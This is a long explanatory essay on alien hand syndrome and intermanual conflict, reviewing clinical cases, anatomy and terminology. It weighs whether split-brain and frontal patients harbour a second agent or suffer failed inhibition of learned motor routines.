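# Alien hand syndrome and intermanual conflict: is there a second agent in the body?

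## What alien hand syndrome is and what the dispute is about

Alien hand syndrome is a family of rare neurological conditions in which one hand moves in ways the person did not intend, or feels as if it belongs to someone else. Unlike twitches or tremors, the movements are coordinated and look purposeful. The hand may pick up a comb, close a drawer or undo a button. Most cases follow a stroke or a degenerative brain disease, and a few follow surgery that cuts the fibres between the two halves of the brain. Neurologists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone intends these movements. Some think a second agent shares the patient's body, while others think the damaged brain merely fails to hold back movements the patient learned long ago.

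The neuroscientist Sergio Della Sala (2005) described in *The anarchic hand* how he and his colleagues took a patient, Mrs GP, to dinner with her family. While they were discussing her condition, her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth, to her dismay. A little later, as she was pleading with the hand not to embarrass her again, it grabbed the ice cream her brother was eating. Her right hand tried to correct this, the two hands struggled, and the ice cream fell on the floor. Mrs GP apologised at length and blamed the hand, which, in her words, had a mind of its own.

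In 1981 the physician Gary Goldberg and two colleagues described two patients who had had strokes on the inner side of the left frontal lobe. One was a woman whose right hand would reach for a nearby object, such as a doorknob, and grasp it, and she could not make it let go. Once, when she was taking off her glasses with her left hand, the right hand came up to keep them on. The other patient's right hand picked up a pencil from a table and began to scribble. In *The anarchic hand syndrome and utilization behavior* (2007), the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie quotes the complaint from Goldberg's report that the hand "will not do what I want it to do" alongside very similar remarks by other patients.

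Such remarks call for a distinction between two experiences that normally occur together. The sense of ownership is the experience of a limb as part of one's own body. The sense of agency is the experience of being the one who makes a movement. When a doctor lifts your arm, you feel that the arm is yours but not that you are moving it. Mrs GP's experience was similar, except that nobody else was moving her hand. As Pacherie puts it, patients like her do not deny that the hand is theirs, but they do deny that its actions are. In other patients the sense of ownership weakens too, and much of the confusion in this field comes from using one name for both groups.

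### The anatomy

The motor cortex in each half of the brain, or hemisphere, mainly controls the hand on the opposite side. A wayward left hand therefore usually indicates damage to the right hemisphere or a problem with the connection between the two. In most people, the left hemisphere also produces most speech, so what patients say about their experience comes mostly from that hemisphere and may not reflect what is happening in the other.

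The corpus callosum is the main bundle of fibres that joins the brain's hemispheres. According to *Callosal disconnection syndrome manifesting as mixed frontal-callosal-posterior alien hand syndrome* (Zainudin, Soo and Yin, 2024), it carries information about movement, touch and vision between them, as well as signals involved in planning. Surgeons sometimes cut all or part of it, in an operation called callosotomy, to treat severe epilepsy that drugs do not control. Much of the early evidence on hands that work against each other comes from people who had this operation.

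The supplementary motor area lies on the inner surface of each frontal lobe, facing the other hemisphere. Della Sala gives two accounts of what it does. It may turn an intention into an unprompted movement, or it may select which movement to make. The premotor cortex, a neighbouring region on the outer surface, is more involved in movements prompted by outside events. The difference between movements a person starts and movements an object triggers recurs throughout the dispute.

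Real patients often don't fit the textbook types neatly because the anterior cerebral artery supplies both the inner wall of the frontal lobe and most of the corpus callosum. A blockage or rupture of this one artery can damage both the supplementary motor area and the fibres beneath it.

### Three forms

Researchers usually divide alien hand syndrome into three forms. Mark (2025), in the review *Alien Hand*, traces this division to the neurologist Todd Feinberg and colleagues, who in 1992 separated a frontal form from a callosal one and saw preliminary signs of a third.

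In the frontal form, the hand gropes for things within reach, grasps them and does not release them. Often neither the patient nor the examiner can easily free the object. In some patients, the hand also uses what it has grasped. Given a comb or a toothbrush, it combs or brushes correctly, but against the patient's wishes. (In the related condition called utilization behaviour, patients use objects in the same way, but the actions don't feel foreign to them.) The grasping can be dangerous. Mark mentions a patient who had to use the other hand to hold back the one reaching for a burning napkin.

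The characteristic sign of the callosal form is intermanual conflict, also called diagonistic dyspraxia, in which one hand opposes or undoes what the other does. For example, one hand turns a page and the other shuts the book. One hand can also do something that neither helps nor hinders the other. One patient in Mark's review was shaving with one hand when the other unzipped his jacket. An account of the callosal form has to explain both kinds of behavior.

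In the posterior form, movements are simpler and the limb typically feels more foreign. Some patients fail to recognise it as their own. The arm may drift upwards without the patient noticing, sensation on that side is poor, and deliberate reaching is clumsy. In 1986, doctors Levine and Rinn described an early case, a woman whose affected hand pinched her other arm and knocked off her glasses. She felt that another being controlled the hand, and she talked to it to try to make it behave. Damage confined to the parietal lobe, the region behind the frontal lobe that deals with touch and the position of the body, is a rare cause. The case report *The "Brother's Arm"*, on a patient with such damage on the right, found very few earlier examples, most with damage on the left.

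*When the diagnosis is in the patient's hand* (Bertini, Lenti and colleagues, 2024), a guide for clinicians, gives the typical damage and cause of each form, and the typical side in a right-handed person.

| Form | Usual hand | Usual damage | Usual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Right | Inner surface of the left frontal lobe, including the supplementary motor area, with or without the corpus callosum | Stroke |
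| Callosal | Left | Corpus callosum alone | Stroke, tumour |
| Posterior | Mostly left | Right parietal lobe | Corticobasal syndrome (a progressive degenerative disease), Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, stroke, slow-growing tumours |

Some patients fit the scheme very closely. *Good Prognosis of Mixed Alien Hand Syndrome by Verbal-Cue Rehabilitation Exercise* (Qu, Gan and colleagues, 2021) reports the treatment of a right-handed woman of 57 who had a different form in each hand. Her right hand gripped a comb, or the examiner's hand, and could not let go. Her left hand interfered with the right when she combed her hair or ate. Her strokes had damaged both the left frontal lobe and the corpus callosum, so each hand behaved as expected from the table.

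Other cases do not fit Bertini and colleagues' claim that in right-handed people the callosal form affects only the left hand. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* (Moghib, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2025), which gathers 72 published cases from 2010 onwards, lists several patients with a callosal form in the right hand, though it does not give handedness, so a few of them may be left-handers. The labels are also unreliable. One of the patients listed with a callosal form in the right hand had a stroke in the parietal lobe and no reported damage to the corpus callosum. A 77-year-old woman with strokes in both parietal lobes, whose symptoms lasted half an hour, appears twice from the same case report, once as a posterior case and once as a frontal one. These inconsistencies are a reason for some caution about counts of how often each form occurs.

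### Where the classifications disagree

Aboitiz, Carrasco and colleagues (2003), in *The alien hand syndrome*, argued that the three forms cannot be reduced to disorders of movement from damage at the front of the brain and disorders of feeling from damage at the back. Intermanual conflict is a disorder of movement, but it goes mostly with damage towards the back of the corpus callosum. They proposed five classes. Three are familiar: hands that oppose each other, hands that feel as if they do not belong, and hands that act purposefully against the patient's will. The other two are the feeling of having an extra hand and a condition they had seen in a single patient of their own, which they named agonistic dyspraxia. When an examiner told this woman to move one hand, that hand stayed still and the other carried out the instruction, although she could imitate one-handed movements normally.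 The examiners sometimes had to hold the moving hand down.

Aboitiz and colleagues also had doubts about Goldberg's patient with the glasses. Her stroke was frontal, but her right hand restored what her left had just removed, which looks like intermanual conflict. They thought damage to the front of the corpus callosum might explain it, so one of the best-known frontal cases may be partly callosal. In 2025 Pacella and colleagues, whose scheme Mark describes, grouped the behaviours in yet another way, with personification of the hand as its own category.

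A deeper disagreement is over whether patients must have lost the sense that the hand is theirs. Mark reports that some investigators diagnose alien hand only if the patient no longer recognises the hand as their own, however it moves. Others use the name for any apparently purposeful movement that the patient did not intend, and many case reports do not record what the patient felt. Bertini and colleagues define the syndrome by unintended movement together with a lost sense of ownership, but then describe awareness as preserved in the frontal form. Mrs GP did not have an alien hand under the strict criterion.

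Patients can also lose the sense of owning the hand in forms other than the posterior one. Two of the callosal patients in Moghib and colleagues' collection said that their left hand belonged to somebody else. Pacherie notes that patients with intermanual conflict tend to disown both the hand and its actions after damage to the back of the corpus callosum, but may still accept the hand as their own after damage further forward. We therefore cannot infer from how a hand moves whether the patient feels it is their own, or the reverse.

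### How the names changed

Case reports described the movements before they had a name. In 1900 the German neurologist Hugo Liepmann published a case of what was then called apraxia, a failure to carry out skilled movements correctly. He was surprised to find that it affected one arm and largely spared the other. In 1907 Van Vleuten described a patient with a tumour that had grown from the left hemisphere into the corpus callosum. The man's right hand kept picking up an object and putting it down, apparently without his intending it. When he was told to touch his nose, his left hand touched his right hand.

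The more famous early case is Kurt Goldstein's 1908 patient, a woman of 57. Her left hand once grabbed her own throat, and it took great effort to pull it away. "There must be an evil spirit in the hand!" she told him. An autopsy later found strokes in her right hemisphere and corpus callosum. Moghib and colleagues begin the history with her, while Zainudin, Soo and Yin credit Van Vleuten with the first description. Mark (1997), in *Alien hand syndrome*, suggests a fair way to divide the credit. Van Vleuten had already reported the movements, and Goldstein was the first to bring out the impression that some other being was responsible for them.

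In the mid-1940s the psychiatrist Andrew Akelaitis introduced the first specific name, diagonistic dyspraxia, for the behavior of two callosotomy patients who acted against their own purposes. One would use her left hand to pull off the clothes she was putting on with her right. The other, who is less often remembered, repeatedly picked up a loaf of bread in a shop and put it back, using the same hand each time. The name therefore covered, from the beginning, a person who reversed his own acts as well as a person whose two hands did opposing things.

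The word "alien" comes from the French *la main étrangère*, "the foreign hand", which Brion and Jedynak described in 1972 in three patients with tumours of the corpus callosum and one with a malformed blood vessel beside it. When the patients held one hand in the other, out of sight, they failed to recognise the held hand as their own. Aboitiz and colleagues say that none of the four made abnormal movements. In Mark's reading of the same paper, one patient's left hand, in full view, wrote gibberish that he felt another person might have produced. On either reading, the main finding concerned the recognition of a hand and had little to do with grabbing.

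The neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen translated the phrase as "alien hand" in 1979 and changed its use. He had seen patients whose hands worked against each other after callosotomy, which he called intermanual conflict. He reserved "alien hand" for a milder state in which the patient finds one hand foreign or uncooperative. Two years later Goldberg and his colleagues applied the term to their stroke patients. After that, according to Mark's older article, "alien hand" covered both disinhibited groping and self-opposition. Other authors later extended it to arms that float upwards, even when the patient had reported nothing alien about them.

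Della Sala blames a mistranslation for the confusion. In 1991 he and two colleagues proposed that "alien hand" should again refer to the feeling that a hand is not one's own, and that purposeful but unwanted movement should be called "anarchic hand". According to Aboitiz and colleagues, Bogen himself later accepted the new term, but most of the field did not. Mark counted more than 260 articles in PubMed that use "alien hand" and 28 that use "anarchic hand". "Alien hand syndrome" works best as the name for the whole family of conditions, and "anarchic hand" for the case that matters most to the dispute, in which a hand makes purposeful, unintended movements while the patient still recognises it as their own.

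### Goals, intentions and agents

Whether an anarchic hand has an agent behind it depends on what an agent is, and the clinical reports often use everyday language to describe this. A movement is goal-directed if it is organised to bring about some result and adjusts when something gets in the way. A hand following a cup as it slides across a tray is making a goal-directed movement, whereas a hiccup is not goal-directed. The movements of an anarchic hand are goal-directed by this standard, and nobody in the dispute denies it.

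Pacherie (2015), in *Conscious Intentions*, describes an intention roughly as a mental state that represents a goal and the means to it, and that helps to bring the goal about by guiding what one does. In her example, a single intention to go to the office governs leaving the house, catching the bus and walking from the stop, though these have little in common as movements. The philosopher Tim Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, distinguishes intentions from volitions by when they exist. An intention, such as the intention to go to the office, can persist while a person sleeps or thinks about other things. A volition, as he uses the term, exists only while it is starting and steering behaviour, as when the person gets up and goes to the office.

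On the standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents it, a being acts intentionally when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. This last condition excludes accidents, as when a climber's wish to be rid of his partner's weight so unnerves him that he loses his grip on the rope. The states must also work together. A being that can act for reasons can combine its desires and beliefs to draw a conclusion about what to do. An intentional agent is therefore a system whose behaviour is guided by its own connected beliefs, goals and intentions.

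Agency need not always require so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses minimal agency in simple organisms that seem to act although they may have no beliefs or desires. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, holds that philosophers who start from human intentional action have trouble saying anything positive about these simpler cases. Whatever controls the anarchic hand might count as a second agent in the sense in which a very simple animal is an agent. The dispute is about the stronger claim that it has intentions.

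The remaining distinction is between the personal level, which covers what we can properly attribute to the whole agent, and the subpersonal level, which covers what we attribute to the agent's working parts. Bayne gives the example of a walk on a beach. Deciding to take the walk is something you do, so it belongs to the personal level. The computations that guide you between the boulders are subpersonal because, although they are finely tuned to your goal, they happen in you and are not something you do.

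One of Bogen's callosotomy patients buttoned his shirt with one hand while the other hand followed behind and unbuttoned it. Unbuttoning is goal-directed, since the fingers must find each button, turn its edge to the slit, push it through, and then stop and move to the next. But it is also a routine that most people have carried out thousands of times and can perform while thinking of something else. The feel of a fastened button might trigger this routine in a brain that can no longer suppress it. The movement would then have a goal without a second agent who held that goal, and it would look the same to an observer.

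If the hand were acting on an intention to undress, its movements would adapt to the circumstances. It would pull down a zip if the shirt had one instead of buttons, and it would deal with a jacket first if the patient put one on over the shirt. It might also stop if the room turned cold, since a system that wants the shirt off for some reason can also acquire a reason to leave it on. The unbuttoning alone doesn't show whether the hand would do any of this. It doesn't rule out a second agent either, because an agent who wanted the shirt off would undo the buttons in the same way. To support the existence of a second agent, we would need evidence that the movement belongs to a wider set of goals and beliefs that are not the patient's.

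### The rival views

Those who believe in a second agent place it in the hemisphere that controls the hand, not in the hand itself, which has no beliefs. Patients do say that the hand wants things, and Bayne observes that clinicians too tend to ascribe the actions to "the hand". On the second-agent view, damage to the corpus callosum can leave each hemisphere perceiving, planning and intending for itself, so the unbuttoning is the work of an agent who usually cannot speak. Feinberg came close to this view in 1997 when, as Della Sala reports, he treated the possibility of two consciousnesses in one individual as the key to the condition.

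Della Sala thinks that explanation is wrong. He argues that after damage to the supplementary motor area, whatever is around the opposite hand triggers motor routines in it that a healthy brain would have inhibited.

Bayne accepts that goals guide the hand but denies that anyone wills its movements, because the states that guide it are not properly connected with what the patient believes and intends. On his view, the body contains only one agent, and that agent does not perform these movements. By contrast, philosophers such as Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal hold that volitions can be unconscious. Their claim is about volitions in general, but it implies that the patient could will the hand's movements without any experience of willing them.

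These views are harder to tell apart in a patient than in theory. Mark first describes the callosal form as the work of two independent units, each able to plan, perceive and contemplate, which may fight for control of the body. Later in the same review, he suggests that the silent hemisphere may only be reacting, quickly and impulsively, to movements the other hemisphere has begun, without weighing the patient's needs. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a recent account of consciousness as the work of two systems, treats the alien hand as a release of the right hemisphere from the left hemisphere's control. This fits either view, because the released hemisphere could be an agent pursuing its own ends or a set of routines that are no longer restrained.

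## The view that each hemisphere is an agent with its own intentions

The case for a second agent is based mainly on people who have lost some or all of the corpus callosum. If their hemispheres formed different plans and could not share them, we would expect their bodies to sometimes do incompatible things. This does happen, but the patients with the most striking conflicts are not always those whose hemispheres are most disconnected.

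### Hands and plans in conflict

Akelaitis, who named diagonistic dyspraxia, reported on about thirty epilepsy patients after callosotomy and found almost nothing wrong with them. Fisher (2000), in the review *Alien Hand Phenomena*, describes the two exceptions in detail. The woman who pulled off her clothes with one hand while putting them on with the other also did many odd things that involved no conflict between her hands. She dried clean dishes and put them back in the pan to be washed again. When she was thirsty, she filled a glass and poured the water away, though she knew she wanted to drink, and she could finish the drink only by concentrating on the thought of it. She would set out to open a window and find herself walking towards the door. Once, unable to move, she cried out, "I want to walk forward but something makes me go backward."

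The other patient, the man who kept picking up a loaf and putting it back, was 27 and left-handed. He once spent five minutes putting bread into a toaster and taking it out again. On his way to fetch coal he stopped at the cellar threshold and stepped back and forth, unable to go on. He had no such trouble when eating, smoking or playing cards.

Akelaitis attributed both patients' behaviour to psychiatric causes. Fisher thinks this was a mistake, which Akelaitis made because he lacked the special tests that reveal a disconnection between the hemispheres. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter (2018) describes a case that shows how easily a competent examiner could miss it. In 1962, Bill Jenkins became the first patient in about twenty years to have the operation. A psychologist asked him to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern, and he scored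 zero using both hands. Bogen then suggested that he use one hand at a time, and he did well with his left hand alone. The psychologist objected that people were supposed to use both hands. He was testing Jenkins, while Bogen was testing Jenkins's right hemisphere, which seems to have been able to do the puzzle if the right hand did not interfere.

Later patients, most of whom had had strokes or burst blood vessels, showed more elaborate conflicts. In 1989 Banks and colleagues described a man, the same one whose left hand unzipped his jacket while he shaved, who was playing draughts (checkers) when his left hand made a move he did not want. He corrected it with his right hand, and the left hand, to his frustration, made the same move again. This suggests intention more strongly than unbuttoning a shirt does, because a player has to choose among several legal moves, and the left hand kept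 to its choice after he reversed it. But much depends on whether the move was a good one, because a hand that simply repeated its last action would also have made it twice.

A woman in Fisher's review took one blouse out of the closet with her left hand and a different one with her right, then put an arm into each. Her left hand pulled off the blouse on her right side, and her right hand put it back on. Each hand had begun a series of steps towards wearing a different blouse, whereas in most reports of intermanual conflict the hands just do and undo the same thing. Mark adds cases in which patients gave two answers to one question. After a stroke in the corpus callosum, one man nodded while denying that he had seen something on his left. In a face recognition test, another patient pointed to the wrong answer with one hand and the correct answer with the other.

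Aboitiz and colleagues report the psychologist Alan Parkin's proposal that these conflicts arise mostly in one-handed tasks with more than one option, such as opening or closing a bottle, and in complex tasks that have not become habitual, such as cooking or choosing clothes. Two agents would disagree in just these tasks, because there is something to decide. But Parkin explained the conflicts differently. He suggested that the hemisphere controlling the hand in use normally inhibits the other through the corpus callosum, and that without this inhibition the other hemisphere joins in. That explains why the unwanted hand moves but leaves open whether the hemisphere that joins in has a plan.

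### When a rival plan stops the whole body

The clearest reports of competing plans involve no struggle between hands. *Conflict of intentions due to callosal disconnection* (Nishikawa et al., 2001) describes three patients who could not carry out whole-body actions because another intention interfered.

The first was a 41-year-old construction worker whose stroke had damaged nearly the whole length of the corpus callosum. In the early weeks his hands opposed each other. He would open a sliding door with his right hand and close it with his left, over and over, until he called his wife to help him through. As this faded, he began stopping on the stairs for ten or twenty minutes because, he explained, a wish to go down had come into his mind while he was going up. One day his doctor found him stepping back and forth in a hospital corridor with a washbowl. He wanted to have a bath and to go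 to the toilet, could not choose, and so was going to the toilet with the washbowl. He could move the bowl to his other hand when told to, but he could not make himself put it down and go.

The second patient, a 50-year-old maintenance worker, had a smaller stroke and never showed intermanual conflict. He would go to the lobby to smoke, find that some vague other desire stopped him, return to his room to start again, and get stuck again. At work he stayed at the top of a stepladder for many minutes, wanting both to come down and not to. He noticed that the conflict arose when he was thinking about what to do, but not when he acted without thinking.

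The third patient was a 23-year-old waitress who had had two operations for a brain tumour. She would freeze with a cup of tea in the air until her mother moved her hand, and she sat for hours in front of her clothes, unable to pick a dress. She also said the opposite of what she meant, telling a friend that an outfit was no good when she wanted to praise it. Unlike the two men, she did not clearly report conflicting desires. She said she had one desire, which vanished as soon as she tried to act on it and left her mind blank.

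Nishikawa and colleagues found four similar patients, including both of Akelaitis's, in older reports. The trouble affected actions the patients started themselves, but not well-practised ones. It was rare during tests, and a command from someone else could end a deadlock.

All of this fits the idea of two agents quite well. If one agent wants to go upstairs and the other down, and neither can persuade the other, the body may well stand still. A practised action requires no decision, so the agents have nothing to disagree about. A spoken command reaches both hemispheres and gives them the same plan. Nishikawa and colleagues prefer a more modest explanation, in which the left hemisphere tends to keep to a purpose while the right responds to changes. They think the corpus callosum normally lets the brain combine these tendencies or dismiss one, and that partial damage to it leaves them competing.

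The modest explanation better fits the fact that the two men knew about both desires. If the wish to go downstairs belonged to another agent, it is puzzling that the man talking to the doctors found it in his own mind. Nishikawa and colleagues suggest that the surviving fibres let feelings from the right hemisphere reach the left, which put them into words. But then the speaker had access to both wishes, and his condition looks more like an extreme form of ordinary indecision. The test results also support the modest explanation. All three patients could name letters or words flashed on the left side of their vision, which people with a fully cut corpus callosum often cannot do. So the hemispheres were still exchanging a good deal of information in the patients who gave the most vivid reports of two plans in one body.

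### What makes intentions belong to one agent

Conflict is a poor way to count agents, because one person can be torn between two holidays and two friends can want the same one. Schechter instead starts by asking what makes several mental states belong to the same agent.

The evidence comes from experiments on split-brain patients. Schechter uses this term for people whose surgeons have cut the whole corpus callosum, and sometimes smaller connecting bundles as well. When such a patient looks at the centre of a screen, whatever appears on the left goes to the right hemisphere, and whatever appears on the right goes to the left hemisphere. In *The split-brain phenomenon*, the first of several blog posts about the book, Schechter gives the example of a patient who sees the word "key" flash on the left and "ring" on the right. He says he saw "ring". When asked to point to a matching picture,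 he chooses a ring with his right hand and a key with his left. He doesn't choose the picture of a key ring with either hand.

Schechter compares the patient's responses to replies from a company's customer service department. If every reply shows an understanding of your latest message but not of how it relates to the earlier ones, you will suspect that different people are answering. Similarly, the patient's responses suggest that somebody saw "key" and somebody saw "ring", but nobody saw both.

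The patient can still find out about the key if he watches his left hand point to it and works out that the word on the left must have been "key". The information then reaches his left hemisphere only through the movement and the sight of it, as it would reach anyone else in the room. In the post *The Duality Claims*, Schechter calls this indirect interaction between mental states. Interaction is direct when it does not pass through action and perception. Seeing your hairbrush under the bed directly causes you to believe that it is there. Believing it is there can also lead you to see it, but only by getting you to look.

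Schechter then argues that direct interactions of this kind are part of what makes a state a perception, a belief or an intention. If beliefs directly caused perceptions as readily as perceptions cause beliefs, we would have no reason to call them by those names. So a thinker is a system within which such states can generally affect one another directly in their usual ways. This standard is deliberately loose, because a great deal of indirect interaction also occurs within a single mind, as when you write yourself a note, and a few direct connections between two minds would not merge them. Schechter claims that after split-brain surgery the usual direct connections hold within each hemisphere's system but mostly fail between the two.

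The connections that matter between intentions are those of practical reasoning, the thinking by which we work out what to do. Suppose you intend to catch the noon train and also to buy bread, and you learn that the bakery opens at noon. You can recognize the conflict by reasoning, without having to observe your own behavior, and you give up one intention or change it. If you intend to catch the train and your brother intends to buy bread, neither of you can detect the conflict by reasoning from your own intentions alone. You find out about it when one of you speaks or sets off in the wrong direction. In *Intentions and Unified Agency* (2012), Schechter argues that the intentions of a split-brain patient's two hemispheres are related in the same way as yours and your brother's. Inference and shared experience link the states within each hemisphere, but they don't link the states of one hemisphere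 to those of the other. The 2018 book calls this intentional autonomy, meaning that each hemisphere can make decisions independently of the other.

The argument also requires each side to have enough of a mind to count as an agent by itself. Lack of connection isn't enough, because your visual system and your digestion don't reason together either, and neither is an agent. Schechter calls the two candidates R, the whole person except for the left hemisphere, and L, the whole person except for the right. They share a brainstem, a heart and a pair of legs. In structure, R is like a person whose left hemisphere has been surgically removed, and L is like a person who has lost the right. Such people exist, and we don't doubt that they think and act. If R would be an agent without the left hemisphere, Schechter sees no reason why R should stop being one because a disconnected left hemisphere is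 still in the skull.

On this account, when a split-brain patient says of her left hand, "I didn't mean to do that", her left hemisphere is speaking, and what it says is true. Her right hemisphere may have meant to do it. Unbuttoning a shirt could then be a fully intentional action, though not one performed by the agent who complains about it.

### Why Schechter still counts one person

In the 2012 paper, Schechter argues that the patient as a whole also remains a unified agent, rather than concluding that the patient has become two people. Schechter's reason is that R's and L's intentions can both move the same body directly, when normally only one individual's intentions can. You can get your brother's arm to rise by asking him or by lifting it, but not just by deciding that it should.

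The 2018 book adds an argument about persons, based on self-awareness. R and L cannot tell themselves apart, so each takes itself to be the whole patient, and they cannot deal with each other as two people do. Schechter summed this up in Washington University in St. Louis' *Splitting the difference* (2018), saying that split-brain patients are one of us "because they are not two of us". On this view, the two agents together make up the person we meet, which is less extravagant than the popular picture of a stranger living in the skull.

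This way of counting has two drawbacks. It gives us three agents (R, L and the whole patient) where we would ordinarily count one, and it makes "agent" mean slightly different things for the parts and for the whole. R and L are each agents because the states within each are connected in reasoning, whereas the whole patient is an agent because two sets of states govern one body, whether or not those sets are connected. If an intentional agent's states must be connected, R and L qualify more clearly than the patient does. Some readers will accept that result as a discovery, and others will see it as a reason to doubt the argument.

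### The objection from unified behaviour

Most philosophers resist this view, according to Schechter's article on split brains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), whereas prominent neuropsychologists who worked with the patients have often written as if there were two minds. The simplest reason for resisting it is that split-brain patients behave like one person. They hold conversations, cook, go for walks and play cards. Two agents with separate intentions controlling the same body would be expected to get in each other's way for much of the day.

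Schechter takes up this objection in the post *The Objection from Unified Behavior*, replying that separate agents need not disagree. Conjoined twins who share part of a body are plainly two people, and they coordinate very well. R and L also have the same past, habits and appetites, so they will often want the same thing. When they do disagree about where to go, they cannot walk off in different directions as two people could. Schechter thinks that each can start a movement against the other's will but can hardly complete one unless the other at least tolerates it. Much of the body's coordination also happens "downstream" of intentions, as the 2012 paper puts it. Once a walk is under way, the lower parts of the nervous system keep the legs in step no matter whose idea it was. Open conflict should therefore be rare even if there are two agents, so its rarity is weak evidence against there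 being two.

Schechter also doubts that conflict is as rare as people suppose. Researchers have seldom watched split-brain patients outside the laboratory, and Schechter found only one study devoted to doing so, by Ferguson, Rayport and Corrie (1985). They asked six patients for permission to follow them for a few days and interview their families. All six agreed, and all six had odd difficulties that seemed to come from the surgery. One hand interfered with the other during dressing, and some patients were so indecisive that making breakfast took hours. The researchers tentatively suggested that conflict between the hemispheres might explain part of this.

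The delays over breakfast resemble the case of the waitress sitting in front of her clothes and are just as hard to interpret. Indecision can come from two agents who want different things or from one agent who has trouble making decisions after major brain surgery and years of severe epilepsy. Schechter accepts that the study is too ambiguous to support the two-agent view and claims only that the study does not undermine it. That seems right, but the view is then left with little support from daily life.

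### Could anything count against it?

Given this reply, perhaps no behaviour could refute the view. Its defenders can explain fighting between the hands as a disagreement between two agents, and cooperation as the two agreeing or one giving in. If the view fits every outcome equally well, no outcome is evidence for it.

The suspicion is largely justified about everyday behaviour, and it weakens the case for the view as well as the case against it. We cannot treat Akelaitis's patients as strong evidence for two agents while treating the many patients who get through the day without trouble as no evidence for a single agent. The conflicts would be good evidence for two agents only if they were much more likely with two agents than without. But if the brain has merely failed to inhibit a habit, we would also expect a hand to undo buttons now and then.

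The view is easier to test in the laboratory, where it predicts that patients with a fully cut corpus callosum will fail to combine what one hemisphere knows with what the other knows, unless they can pass the information through some outward sign. Experimenters call this cross-cueing and have to watch for it. Schechter's book describes how a patient might trace the letters of a word with the left hand on the back of the right, so that the left hemisphere could feel what the right had seen. If patients reliably chose the key ring with no opportunity for cross-cueing, the argument would lose its main support.

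An experiment on planning would be even better. Experimenters could show only the right hemisphere that a red box contains money, and only the left that a green key opens the box. A single reasoner would reach for the green key to get the money. If each hemisphere were a separate agent, the right would want to open the box but not know how, and the left would know how but have no reason to do it. If a patient reliably took the green key, that would be strong evidence against the two-agent view, at least for that patient.

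The closest test of this view is a set of experiments that the psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017, and the results were mixed. Split-brain patients responded to things on either side of their vision, and they were equally accurate whether they used speech, the left hand or the right hand. According to the textbook account, they should have been able to respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with speech or the right hand. But when they had to say whether a thing on the left matched a thing on the right, they did no better than chance. Pinto and colleagues concluded that surgery had divided perception but left a single agent in control of all the responses.

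Schechter has several answers, most of which appear in a discussion under the post on unified behaviour. The original research papers, unlike the textbooks, never showed that patients were wholly unable to make such crossed responses. Cross-cueing might have helped. The hemispheres can also coordinate movement at a low level without sharing intentions. And each hemisphere might be able to move both hands and even to produce a few words. Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, add that Pinto's argument relies on a conception of unified consciousness based on agency, which is only one of two that we need to keep apart. (Schechter returned to the subject in *Action unity of consciousness* (2025).)

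Each of these answers is reasonable, and experimenters could check most of them. But if either hemisphere can move either hand, as suggested, we can't assume that an unwanted movement of the left hand in alien hand syndrome expresses an intention of R's. L's own side of the brain could have produced the movement without L's intending it.

The failure to compare left with right remains, and it is the best evidence for division. A single reasoner who consciously saw both things should be able to say whether they match. But matching pictures tests perception. Schechter can infer divided intentions from divided perception only if decisions also draw on the same separate stores of information and never come together afterwards. The key-and-ring responses make that plausible for simple choices such as where to point. They provide much less evidence about whether R forms the kind of plan that would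 explain a second blouse or a repeated move at draughts. The two-agent view is testable, but the tests so far bear more directly on what each hemisphere knows than on what it intends.

### Why the argument does not reach frontal damage

Many of the patients in this dispute have damage to one frontal lobe. Goldberg and others have argued that such damage can cause alien hand syndrome without injury to the corpus callosum. If they are right, Schechter's argument does not apply as it stands to patients whose corpus callosum is intact. Its central premise is false of them, because their hemispheres can still exchange perceptions and their intentions can still interact in reasoning. For example, someone who saw "key" on one side and "ring" on the other could choose the key ring.

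Dividing the agents by hemisphere also doesn't fit the frontal form of alien hand syndrome. This form usually affects the right hand, which the left hemisphere controls. The left hemisphere also controls speech, so in these cases the same hemisphere moves the hand and produces the patient's statement "I didn't mean to do that." A defender of a second agent would have to find two agents inside the left hemisphere, and no surgeon has made a cut there that would explain their separation.

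The frontal cases also offer a weaker candidate for a second agent. Schechter can compare R and L to people who have lost one hemisphere because R and L each have a largely intact hemisphere. In frontal cases, the hemisphere that controls the wayward hand has lost some of its capacity to start and withhold movement. Nishikawa and colleagues suspect that consciously experiencing a decision to act requires a well-preserved hemisphere, in which both the inhibitory system and the system that responds to the surroundings work. If so, a hemisphere with a damaged frontal lobe is unlikely to support an additional agent.

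Callosal and frontal damage also produce different behaviour. According to Nishikawa and colleagues, when callosal damage alone causes unwanted movements of the left hand, the trigger tends to be a deliberate action of the right hand. After frontal damage, the hand responds directly to things around it. Fisher similarly distinguishes the unwanted additions and reversals of callosal patients from the reaching, groping and inability to let go that follow frontal damage. He classes the frontal behaviours as reflexes of the frontal lobe.

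Many patients have both kinds of damage. Schechter's argument would apply to them to the extent that their hemispheres had stopped sharing information, which doctors can test by flashing words to one side of the visual field or by putting objects in one hand out of sight. But if a patient passes those tests and still can't stop her hand from grasping a doorknob, the grasping needs a different explanation, and the damaged frontal lobe is the obvious place to look for it.

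## The view that the hand runs motor routines the brain has failed to inhibit

The disinhibition view compares alien hand syndrome to an ordinary mistake. Della Sala imagines someone driving off for the weekend on a Saturday morning. Where the route crosses the road to the office, the driver absent-mindedly turns and heads for work for a while before noticing. The familiar junction set off a learned sequence of actions, and the driver failed to suppress it. We don't suppose that a second driver wanted to go to the office. On this view, something similar happens to the patient who cannot let go of a doorknob, except that brain damage stops her from correcting the mistake.

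### From seeing an object to grasping it

Psychologists use the term affordances for the actions an object invites, such as grasping a mug by its handle or pressing a light switch. According to *Should I stay or should I go?*, a review of how people plan actions, seeing a tool automatically activates the movements we normally use with it. Even a picture of something graspable activates the supplementary motor area. This effect may be stronger than normal in an alien hand, as *Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome* reports of one patient.

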